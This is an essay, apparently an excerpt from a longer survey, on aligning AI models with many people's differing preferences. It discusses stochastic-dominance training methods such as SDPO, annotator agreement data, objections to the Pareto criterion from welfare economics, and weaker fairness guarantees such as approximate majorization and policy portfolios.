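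If the policy matches q, no nondecreasing social welfare function of the rankers' expected utilities can fall. The claim in the paper's abstract, improvement under "any social welfare function", is too broad, but the version in its conclusion is correctly limited to nondecreasing functions. "Improvement" also includes no change. For example, if Ana's and Ben's rankings were exactly opposite, the target would be the equal split, and training would leave the baseline unchanged.

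### The Point Bot experiment

Point Bot is a simulated robot that travels across a flat map from a start to a goal. In this experiment, both rankers prefer shorter paths, but only one wants to avoid the map's gray regions. Farajzadeh and colleagues trained a baseline policy to imitate demonstrations that reflected both preferences, then tried to improve it without using the demonstrations again.

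They compared SDPO with two other methods. The idealised "reward model" method maximises a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, plus a bonus for varied paths. Self-play preference optimization trains the policy to win pairwise comparisons, much like Nash learning.

| Measure | Reward model | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, ranker 1 | +0.843 | +1.800 | +0.620 |
| Reward change, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | +0.438 |
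| Change in average reward | +0.549 | +1.772 | +1.090 |
| Dominance score, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance score, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

The first three rows show changes from the baseline in standard deviations, which measure how much rewards varied under the baseline policy. The average reward has its own standard deviation, so its change isn't the midpoint of the two rankers' changes. For the dominance score, Farajzadeh and colleagues took 100 paths from the new policy and 100 from the baseline, and counted how many they could pair one-to-one so that the ranker preferred the new path in each pair. The win rate is how often a ranker prefers a new path to a baseline path.

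Only SDPO improved the reward for both rankers. Self-play raised the average reward by 1.772 but lowered the reward for ranker 2. SDPO raised the average by 1.090, about 38 per cent less than self-play.

Whether this was worth it depends on the social welfare function. Moving from SDPO's policy to the self-play policy would give ranker 1 another 1.180 and take 0.661 from ranker 2. By Sen's test for partial comparability, this move is certain to raise the sum if we know the relative weights of the two scales within a factor of 1.7. Someone who judges a change by its smallest gain would choose SDPO, because self-play leaves one ranker worse off.

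The two rankers' interests conflicted, although both could still gain. The three reward changes for each method are consistent with each other only if the rankers' rewards had a correlation of roughly −0.5 under the baseline, meaning that paths with a higher reward for one ranker tended to have a lower reward for the other.

The reward-model result is harder to interpret because the method had access to the true rewards, yet its average gain was the smallest of the three. A policy that maximised the equally weighted average would have gained at least 1.772, since self-play achieved that much. Unequal weights, the bonus for variety or poor optimisation may explain the gap, so the result is weak evidence against methods that use rewards. A more informative comparison would have maximised the average reward while forbidding a loss for either ranker.

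The paths also differed. The reward-model policy collapsed to one kind of path. Self-play produced both kinds, though it seldom avoided the gray regions. SDPO produced both kinds and a range of compromises between them.

### How strong is the evidence?

SDPO's dominance score for ranker 2 is 98.8 per cent, just short of full dominance. Two batches of 100 paths from the same policy would score about 92 per cent on average if there were no ties, because each new path only needs a partner that is slightly worse. A high score therefore doesn't prove dominance, and a policy that does dominate the baseline can score just below 100 by chance. The win rates of 69 and 72 per cent are clearer evidence that both rankers gained, since an unchanged policy would win about half the time.

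The experiment used two simulated rankers and one navigation task, and the published results don't include the variation between training runs. The paper is a three-page extended abstract, and no full-length version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Applying the method to a language model would raise further problems. Every ranker has to order the same batch of outputs, but developers usually ask different people to compare different pairs of answers. Real rankings also contain mistakes. If Ben accidentally ranked an answer he likes below Ana's favourite, the algorithm could treat a harmful change as one that everyone supports. Finally, the guarantee covers only people whose rankings the developer has collected.

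### Safe changes that the method misses

SDPO moves probability between two outputs only if all rankers agree on their order. This is enough to make a change safe, but some safe changes don't meet this condition. Suppose the baseline gives four outputs a quarter of the probability each, and two users rank them as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | y₁ | x₁ | y₂ | x₂ |
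| Ben | y₂ | x₁ | y₁ | x₂ |

Giving y₁ and y₂ half the time each would dominate the baseline for both users. The probabilities are the same for Ana and Ben:

| Policy | First choice | One of top two | One of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| y₁ or y₂, evenly | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No series of moves that both users accept leads to this policy. Both users rank x₂ last, so they accept moving its probability to any other output. But Ben objects to moving probability from x₁ to y₁, and Ana objects to moving it from x₁ to y₂, so the probability of x₁ can never fall below 25 per cent.

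The even mix can't leave either user worse off than the baseline, because its parts offset each other. Dividing x₂'s share equally between y₁ and y₂ raises each user's chance of a top-two output from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Dividing x₁'s share in the same way would hurt some users by itself, but after the first change it only brings that chance back to 50 per cent.

Agreed moves can take the policy as far as 37.5 per cent each for y₁ and y₂ and 25 per cent for x₁. The even mix is better than this for a user who values x₁ at less than the average of y₁ and y₂, and worse for one who values it at more, so neither policy dominates the other. Here the restriction limits which improvement we can choose but still allows one.

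If there are only two rankers and neither has ties, a policy with no agreed move left is ordinally efficient. No output it still uses is ranked below another output by both rankers. The two therefore disagree about every pair of outputs in use and rank them in exactly opposite orders, so any shift of probability up one ranker's order moves it down the other's. Moving probability to outputs that both rank lower wouldn't help either.

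With more rankers, a method that makes only agreed moves can stop too early. In the earlier example with four users, the baseline gives c or d, and an even mix of a and b dominates it for every user. But there is no pair of outputs that all four users rank in the same order, so SDPO would leave the baseline unchanged.

A developer could fix this by choosing each batch's target with a linear program, as Aziz and colleagues do for ordinal efficiency. The program would require that nobody's top-k probabilities fall, whether or not people agree on individual pairs. For 10 rankers and a batch of 20 outputs, this takes 190 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily.

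Using only cases of agreement can also discard useful information. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to choose which pairs of answers to label when training a language model on several objectives. Excluding pairs on which the objectives conflicted lowered the average reward in all nine settings, even though other pairs replaced them. Shirali and colleagues did recover the best average policy from unanimous choices, but their simulated users chose with some randomness, so users with opposite preferences sometimes agreed by chance, and those choices carried information about the conflict. The newer experiment removed conflicting pairs altogether. It also measured average reward across objectives, so its result doesn't show whether using conflicting pairs would harm particular people.

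### Learning from demonstrations

SDPO grew out of earlier work on imitation learning, in which a policy learns from examples. Standard methods try to match or exceed the demonstrators' average reward, which can produce a compromise policy that resembles none of the demonstrators. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) instead try to make the imitator's distribution of rewards dominate the demonstrators' across a range of reward functions.

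For example, suppose we score routes by length and roughness, where lower scores are better. Half of the demonstrated routes score (2, 8), and the other half score (8, 2). An imitator that always takes a route scoring (5, 5) matches the demonstrators' average for any weighting of the two scores. But for someone who cares only about length, half of the demonstrated routes are better than the imitator's route, so the imitator doesn't dominate the demonstrations.

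An imitator that takes routes scoring (1, 7) and (7, 1) equally often does dominate the demonstrators. We can pair its (1, 7) routes with their (2, 8) routes and its (7, 1) routes with their (8, 2) routes, and the imitator's route is better on both scores in each pair. The imitator is therefore better for everyone who prefers short, smooth routes, however they weigh length against roughness.

The method finds such pairs with optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total penalty, and uses them to train the imitator. Unlike SDPO, it compares the new policy with demonstrations and needs no rankings from individual users. It protects people whose reward functions lie within the chosen range.

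### Dominance over a single reward

Other researchers have used stochastic dominance to train language models, but with one score for all users, so their guarantee is different even though it has the same name.

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy on answers labelled "chosen" or "rejected". Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. One version of the method sorts the chosen and rejected scores separately, compares the lowest with the lowest, the second-lowest with the second-lowest, and so on, and penalises the policy wherever the chosen score isn't far enough above the rejected one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to 805 questions, from 17.1 to 31.3 per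 cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for DPO. But the labels merge everyone's preferences before training begins, so the method can't protect someone who would have labelled the answers differently.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to the harmfulness of answers. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, uses a learned model to estimate a harmfulness score for each answer and limits the policy's average score. A policy can have a low average and still occasionally give very harmful answers. The newer method therefore compares the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference policy, and can give extra weight to the highest scores.

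Even full dominance of this kind can leave some users worse off. Suppose Ana's loss is 2 and Ben's is 8 under the reference policy, while Ana's is 7 and Ben's is 1 under a new policy. Sorted from lowest to highest, the losses fall from 2 and 8 to 1 and 7, so the new distribution is better, but Ana is much worse off. Like rank dominance in welfare economics, the test compares losses at each rank, regardless of which user has them.

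Their training constraint is weaker still. It requires the cost reductions across the distribution to total at least a set amount, but doesn't limit the increases. If the costs went from 2 and 8 to 0 and 9, the change could satisfy the constraint even though the worst cost rose. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the constraint doesn't by itself establish dominance, but they report that the remaining violations typically approach zero as training converges.

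They tested seven versions on a 3-billion-parameter model. The cost model itself classified 88 to 97 per cent of the answers as safe, depending on the version, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the reference policy. Five versions did better than Safe RLHF. These results support paying attention to rare harms, but don't show whether any group of users was left worse off.

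*Beyond Expectations* (Cen et al., 2026) uses dominance more generally to make learning systems cautious about risk, including in portfolio choice. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses dominance to infer rewards from behaviour when the rewards are uncertain.

### Several objectives at once

*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman et al., 2026) comes closer to a guarantee for many users. Its method keeps several rewards separate and compares their joint distribution under a new policy with that under the current one. The policy is trained to reduce the largest violation of dominance. If each reward belonged to one user and first-order dominance held without violations, every user's reward distribution would be at least as good as before. Unlike SDPO, the method needs numerical rewards, so a developer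 would first have to estimate them for each user.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) also keeps objectives separate, and it trains language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It proves that its algorithm converges to a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. This is a form of efficiency, but an objective can still end up below its baseline.

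## How often can everyone gain, and what speaks against requiring it?

A developer who compares answers two at a time will seldom find a change that suits everybody. If n people each rank two answers at random and independently, the chance that they all agree is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50 per cent for two people, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

Adding outputs makes it more likely that everyone agrees on how to rank some pair, but only slowly. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, and ten people who rank the outputs at random will all agree on the order of an average of about 0.4 pairs. To expect one agreed pair among n such people, a developer needs about 2^(n/2) outputs, which is 32 for ten people, about 1,000 for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 100.

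The prospects are better if the developer knows people's utilities. Any small shift of probability that hurts Ana would help her in reverse, so half of all possible shifts are good for her. The question is whether one shift lies in the good half for all n people. J. G. Wendel proved a theorem in 1962 that gives the chance when utilities are random and the baseline policy sometimes gives each of m outputs:

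2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−2)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (Random here means that people's utilities are independent, and that any set of utilities is as likely as its mirror image.) With two outputs only the first term remains, which brings back 2^(1−n). For ten people, the chance rises quickly with the number of outputs:

| Outputs in use | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
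|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some change helps all ten | 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |

When there are more possible answers than people, everyone can almost always gain something, although the gain may be tiny. Near-copies of an answer don't count as extra answers, because people value them alike. If everyone judges answers by the same five features, with random weights, the chance that 100 people can all gain is below one in 10²³, however many answers there are. But if all 100 care at least a little about accuracy, making answers more accurate without changing the other features helps all of them.

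### How much real people agree

Real preferences are far from random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two data sets in which several annotators compared the same answers. Preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Four annotators choosing at random would split on 87.5 per cent. These shares leave out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so they miss some mild disagreement. On 11 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

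Most of this disagreement did not come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of the answers contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent.

Agreement also varies with the task. Two annotators agreed 78 per cent of the time in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, and 72 per cent in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of texts, and two readers agreed 52 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

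Published data can make agreement among annotators look higher than it was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, excluded samples with large disagreement, partly on the grounds that these tasks were too subjective. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared how well models handle social situations, likewise discarded items on which all three annotators gave different verdicts.

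Noise in people's answers, by contrast, can make agreement look rarer than it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68 per cent of 75 cases. If people have settled preferences and misreport them at random, they report them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four people with identical preferences would then all pick the same answer on only 41 per cent of pairs. Conversely, three people who really split two to one would look unanimous 16 per cent of the time. Ten people are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and some ratings may not reflect a settled preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who made up a preference on the spot, using whichever criterion came to mind.

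Many of these disagreements may also matter little to the people involved. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), at least two of three annotators found more than one answer acceptable on 79 per cent of 107 prompts. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that annotators in a pilot study struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. If Ben hardly minds which of two acceptable answers he gets, a ban on any loss to him protects him from very little.

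Unanimity is still unlikely in a large group. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring one answer, ten people will all prefer it about 35 per cent of the time, and 100 people about once in 38,000 times. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. They often disagreed, sometimes splitting almost evenly.

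How often everyone can gain depends on which answers are available as well as on people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied widely within each country. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41 per cent of these preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. A method such as SDPO, which chooses among the baseline policy's own outputs, can't find an improvement that depends on an answer the baseline never gives.

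### Who the guarantee covers

A developer can test a change on only a few of the people who will use the model. Suppose the change harms a share s of all users. The chance that n randomly chosen users include nobody it harms is (1 − s)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when s = 3/n. So if the change harms none of the n users, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it harms at most about 3/n of the population. With 300 test users, the bound is 1 per cent, which means that the change could still harm up to a million people on a service with 100 million users. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million test users.

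The 300 users must be new ones whose preferences played no part in choosing the change. Five people who rank 20 outputs at random will agree on about 12 of the 190 pairs, so a developer who searches for unanimous pairs will find some even if the agreement is only chance. The bound also applies to the population as a whole, not to each group in it. If only ten of the 300 users belong to a minority, the change could harm up to 26 per cent of that minority at the same level of confidence.

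*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that unanimity in one sample may not carry over to another. Two pools of annotators judged the same items. On 2,885 of them (27.6 per cent), each pool was unanimous, but the two pools contradicted each other on 9.2 per cent of those. The paper treats this figure as a floor because items on which both pools are unanimous tend to be easy.

No sample can protect every possible user, since for any real change we can imagine someone whose preferences make it a loss. A sample of users also doesn't protect people who don't use the model. For example, Ana and Ben may both want a model that writes more convincing fake reviews, but those reviews could hurt a restaurant owner who isn't in the sample.

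### Objections to requiring it of every change

The Pareto criterion has two uses. As a condition on every change, it forbids anything that leaves someone worse off. As a sufficient reason, it supports a change from which someone gains and nobody loses, but other changes can still be supported for other reasons. Objections about the baseline, silence and refused compensation apply only to the first use. Objections about rights, mistaken beliefs and equality apply to both.

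James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known defence of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more people have to agree, the less each person needs to fear that others will impose a loss on them, and under unanimity they don't need to fear this at all. But agreement also takes longer to reach, and people can hold out for a better deal. Weighing these effects, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a sensible group would accept less than unanimity for most everyday decisions, and would want unanimity mainly when it chooses the voting rules themselves.

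The political scientists Brian Barry and Douglas Rae replied that people also suffer from decisions a group fails to make. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, a unanimity rule lets the owner veto any limit on the smoke. Rae considered voters who are each as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. If five such people vote independently, majority rule gives each of them the result they want 69 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity for change lowers this to 53 per cent, because one opponent can defeat everybody else.

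Defenders answer that the neighbours can pay the owner for a filter, and that reform has to start from people's current situation. This is a poor answer if the owner had no right to pollute, and users of a language model can't pay one another. It seems better to concede the point and ask whether people have a claim to what the baseline gives them. If they don't, a developer could measure losses from a fairer reference policy.

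*Pareto versus Welfare* (Hockett 2008) describes the requirement that nobody be made worse off as a veto. This veto gives people bargaining power only if the test uses the preferences they report rather than their true utilities. Suppose the baseline gives a, b and c equally often, Ana ranks them a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c. SDPO divides c's share equally between a and b. If Ana pretends to like b least, a becomes the only output that both appear to rank above c, so it receives all of c's share. Ben still does better than under the baseline, but Ana gains and Ben loses compared with what they would get if she reported truthfully.

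The Pareto criterion can't rank two policies if each is better for somebody. This gap can be harmless if a Pareto improvement is treated as sufficient but not necessary to justify a change, because a social welfare function can settle the remaining choices. But if every change must be a Pareto improvement, the baseline stays in place whenever the alternative would hurt somebody. Defenders of this requirement can use a welfare function too, but only to choose among changes that hurt nobody.

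**Compensation.** In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor discussed the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, tariffs that kept grain expensive and benefited landlords. He argued that economists could recommend such a change if the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually paid. Under John Hicks's test, a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the gainers to give it up. Anyone who requires that nobody lose must reject many changes that pass these tests, including some that would greatly raise average utility.

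Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose two policies produce different goods, which people could then share out differently:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 6 | 2 |
| Old policy, after a transfer to Ben | 2 | 7 |
| New policy | 1 | 6 |
| New policy, after a transfer to Ana | 7 | 3 |

Moving from (6, 2) to the new policy's (1, 6) passes the test, because a transfer could then lead to (7, 3), which both people prefer to (6, 2). Moving back also passes, because a transfer could lead to (2, 7), which both prefer to (1, 6). Scitovsky therefore required that a change pass the test and its reversal fail. This removes the contradiction but doesn't answer the more basic complaint that a payment Ana never receives does nothing for her. If the gainers do pay, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so no separate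 test is needed.

Hicks also argued that, over many changes, almost everyone would end up ahead. I. M. D. Little and other critics doubted this, but the argument deserves more weight here. Suppose each change gives a gain of 1 to 60 per cent of users, chosen afresh at random, and a loss of 1 to the rest. A single change leaves 40 per cent worse off, but after 100 changes only about 2 per cent are worse off than at the start. A rule that blocked every change that made anyone worse off would have left everyone where they started.

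The argument fails if the same people lose every time. But when different people lose from one change to the next, a developer can apply the requirement to a whole release instead of to each change in it. A change of +5 for Ana and −1 for Ben fails the requirement, and so does a change of −1 for Ana and +5 for Ben, but together they give each user +4.

### Objections to treating it as a sufficient reason

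**Rights.** Sen illustrated his 1970 *liberal paradox* with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

If reading is a private matter, the prude may decide whether to read the book. He would rather not, so "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads". The neighbour has the same right and would rather read it, so "the neighbour reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the neighbour reads", so the ranking runs in a circle. Sen proved that any rule will produce such circles for some preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide one choice of their own.

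One reply is that the two men could sign a contract requiring the prude to read the book. Sen answered that somebody would have to watch the prude to enforce it. Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on the options a group may choose between, not as part of how it ranks them. Sen suggested giving less weight to preferences about other people's private affairs. For a language model this is easy, at least in principle, by asking users only about the answers they themselves receive. The condition on every change needs the same restriction, since otherwise the prude could veto the neighbour's reading.

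**Beliefs.** People may also support a change for reasons that can't all be right. In an earlier example, Ana and Ben each welcomed an update because each expected to be the one who gained. Their preferences and beliefs both differ, but the differences cancel out, so both support the update. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

Unanimity can mislead even when people want the same thing. Suppose an update gives two users, Ana and Ben, +1 each unless it has two faults together, when each loses 5. Ana knows it has the first fault and thinks the second is 10 per cent likely, while Ben knows it has the second and thinks the first is 10 per cent likely. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 and supports the update, but if they shared what they know, they would learn that both will lose 5. More simply, annotators can all be wrong by preferring a confident false answer to a hesitant true one.

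Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should count only when a choice depends on probabilities everyone accepts. Another remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. Either remedy helps with the clear cases, and a developer can at least check the facts in an answer before asking who likes it. But someone has to decide which beliefs are mistaken, and the Pareto criterion was attractive partly because it seemed to leave such judgements to the people concerned. Mistaken beliefs also cause problems if every change must meet the Pareto criterion, because a groundless fear can block an update that would help everyone.

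Hockett makes a similar point about fairness. A social welfare function needs a standard for whose utilities count and how to combine them, and everyone can prefer an outcome that violates that standard. He would therefore define "better off" by the standard, not by preference alone. This removes the conflict, but people then have to agree on a theory of fairness before they can recognise a Pareto improvement.

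*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) raises a puzzle about lotteries. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and that slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, heads makes both of them artists, with slightly better lives than the artist has in the first lottery, and tails makes both bankers. The second lottery improves each person's prospects, yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first.

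We could conclude that better prospects for everyone don't always make a lottery better. Tarsney and colleagues take the case mainly as evidence against the view that some lives are incomparable. They add that someone who holds that view would do best to keep the principle about prospects and accept that a lottery can be better without having a better outcome. This seems more natural if we care about lotteries because of what they offer each person.

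**Equality in several goods.** When one comparable number measures each person's utility, every Pareto improvement also passes generalized Lorenz dominance, so inequality aversion never stands in its way. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that this harmony ends when people consume several goods and have different tastes. Suppose Ana's utility is three times her food plus her books, while Ben's is his food plus three times his books:

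| Allocation | Ana's food, books | Ben's food, books | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 1 | 10, 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Q | 8, 3 | 9, 4 | 27 | 21 |
| R | 6, 10 | 1, 7 | 28 | 22 |
| S | 4, 9 | 3, 8 | 21 | 27 |

In P, Ben has more of both goods. Giving Ana one unit of food and two books leads to Q, where Ben still has more of both but by less, so an egalitarian may call Q at least as good as P. Both people gain in the move from Q to R. In R, Ana has more of both goods, and giving Ben two units of food and one book leads to S, which is more equal than R. Both people gain in the move from S back to P. Anyone who accepts both kinds of step as improvements therefore ends up back at P after a series of improvements.

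Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that such conflicts arise as soon as two people's preferences differ. If the total of each good is fixed, the conflicts disappear for a group of two, but not for a group of three or more. Applying the Pareto criterion first, and using transfers only where it doesn't rank the options, doesn't help, because the rankings still form a circle.

An egalitarian can avoid this problem by measuring inequality in utility instead of goods. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are comparable, the gap between them is 6 in all four allocations, and each transfer only swaps who is behind. This approach requires comparing utility levels between people, which the Pareto criterion does not require.

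Fleurbaey and Trannoy instead keep the Pareto criterion and weaken the concern for equality, but they think comparing goods directly can make sense when preferences are unknown or shouldn't count. Their example is the black market in kidneys, which reveals how much poor people would accept for a kidney and how much rich people would pay. Both sides may prefer the sale, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt that a welfare assessment should use those preferences.

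## What can one model guarantee when not everyone can gain?

In the earlier model with three possible outputs, a is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, b is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and c is worth 8 to Ana and 0.8 to Ben. If the baseline policy always gives b, a rule that neither person may lose blocks every change. A developer who finds that rule too strict can make one of several weaker promises that researchers have worked out.

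### Close to the best for every k

Generalized Lorenz dominance compares a new policy with the baseline on the sum of the k lowest utilities, for every k. We can also compare the new policy with the best available policy for each k and allow some shortfall. A policy is *approximately majorized* within a factor α if, for every k, the sum of its k lowest utilities is at least 1/α of the highest sum that any available policy achieves for that k.

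Always giving c does well by this standard. The highest achievable minimum is 0.98, and c's minimum is 0.8. The highest achievable sum is 10, and c's sum is 8.8. The ratio 0.98/0.8 is larger than 10/8.8, so α is 1.22.

Ashish Goel and Adam Meyerson studied this idea in 2006. Such a policy is also within a factor α of the best under every social welfare function W that is symmetric, nondecreasing and concave, provided W isn't negative when everyone has zero. (A function is concave if its value at any weighted average of two profiles is at least the same weighted average of its values at those profiles.) The proof builds on the theorem about generalized Lorenz dominance.

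Let u be the policy's profile, v any other achievable profile, and αu the profile u with every utility multiplied by α. By definition, the sum of the k lowest utilities in αu is at least the sum of the k lowest in v, for every k. A symmetric concave function never falls when a better-off person transfers utility to a worse-off one without reversing their order, because the new profile is a weighted average of the old profile and a copy with the two people's utilities swapped. So W(αu) ≥ W(v).

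Now u is itself a mixture: it combines αu, with weight 1/α, and the profile in which everyone has zero. By concavity,

W(u) ≥ W(αu)/α + (1 − 1/α) × W(0) ≥ W(αu)/α ≥ W(v)/α.

The converse also holds, because the sum of the k lowest utilities is a function of this kind. Always giving c therefore achieves at least 82 per cent of the best possible value under every power mean with p up to 1 and every generalized Gini function. (For the Nash product, the guarantee applies to its nth root.)

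The smallest possible α depends on the available outputs. Without c, the best compromise is an even mix of a and b, which achieves 55 per cent of both the highest minimum and the highest sum, so α rises to 1.82.

Lotteries give a general bound on α. Let m be the highest achievable minimum utility and A the highest achievable average, and assume that m is positive and no utility is negative. The best achievable average of the k lowest utilities rises with k, from m to A. We start with the policy that is best for k = 1, which achieves at least half of the best average for every k until that best average reaches 2m. We then add the policy that is best for the k at that point, and continue in the same way. This takes at most 1 + log₂(A/m) policies. If we mix L policies equally, the mixture achieves at least 1/L of each policy's sum of the k lowest utilities, for every k, so α is at most 2L. For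 example, if A = 8m, four policies are enough and α is at most 8, however many people there are. We could also mix the best policy for each k, so α never has to exceed the number of people.

*Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Goel and Meyerson's bound has the same form. In some problems α can be exactly 1. Suppose three people share 12 units of money, Ana may receive at most 3, and utility equals money. Then giving Ana 3 and the others 4.5 each is best for every k. One allocation is best for every k whenever the only limits are caps on what each set of people can receive in total, and adding a person raises the cap by less when the set is already larger. The paper also gives an example outside this class in which α must grow in proportion to the number of people. A language model's outputs won't usually meet this condition,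 since the same answer is worth different amounts to different users.

The guarantee doesn't protect any particular person. Ben loses 0.2 in the move from b to c, and somebody could lose far more under a policy with a small α if another person took over their position. A developer also needs a lot of information to use the guarantee. Utility levels and gains must be comparable between people, and zero must be meaningful, because adding the same number to every utility changes α.

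### A small set of candidates

If no single policy is good enough under every function, a developer can prepare several. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) defines a *portfolio* as a set of policies such that, for every power mean with p at most 1, at least one policy in the set achieves a given share of the best possible value.

The portfolio can be small even for a large population. Suppose the largest possible reward is 100 times the smallest. As p rises from minus infinity to 1, the highest achievable power mean never falls, and it rises by at most a factor of 100. We start with the policy that has the highest minimum. Its power mean also never falls as p rises, so it stays above 90 per cent of the highest achievable mean until that mean has grown by a factor of 1/0.9. We then add the policy that is best at that p, and repeat. This takes at most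 44 policies to guarantee 90 per cent, and 7 to guarantee 50 per cent.

In practice, far fewer were enough. Kim and colleagues tested portfolios on aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster, on phone calls by an Indian maternal health programme, and on a simulated taxi with four routes. The table gives the share of the best value that each portfolio achieved at its worst p:

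| Number of policies | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 97% |

A portfolio of five policies reached 100 per cent for disaster aid, and one of seven did for health calls. The taxi results were less regular, probably because of randomness in training: eight policies reached 87 per cent and ten reached 99 per cent. In all three tasks the candidates came from a fixed set of policies trained beforehand, so the percentages compare each portfolio with the best policy in that set, and better policies may exist outside it.

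Finding a good portfolio can take a lot of computation. Finding the seven policies for health calls took 69 searches for a best policy, although a simpler method reached 99 per cent with only seven searches.

A portfolio needs the same kind of information as the power means, and it leaves the choice of p to whoever picks the policy. That person can at least see how each choice would affect different groups before making it. But the one policy they pick for everybody may leave any given person worse off than under the baseline.

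### Limits on individual losses

A developer can also aim for the highest average and cap what each person may lose. If the baseline always gives b, the best policy for each cap on Ben's loss is as follows:

| Ben may lose at most | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 0.5 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first 0.2 of permitted loss raises the sum by 7.8, and the remaining 0.8 raises it by 1.2. When a good compromise like c exists, allowing a small loss achieves most of the gain that a ban on any loss would prevent.

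*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute such policies for thousands of people. It describes each option by numerical features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with weights estimated from that person's own choices. It then considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. The model's *impact* is a list of how far its choices shift each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random.

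A person's welfare is the sum of the numbers in the impact, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact. The achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so a linear program can find the highest average welfare that keeps everyone above a chosen floor.

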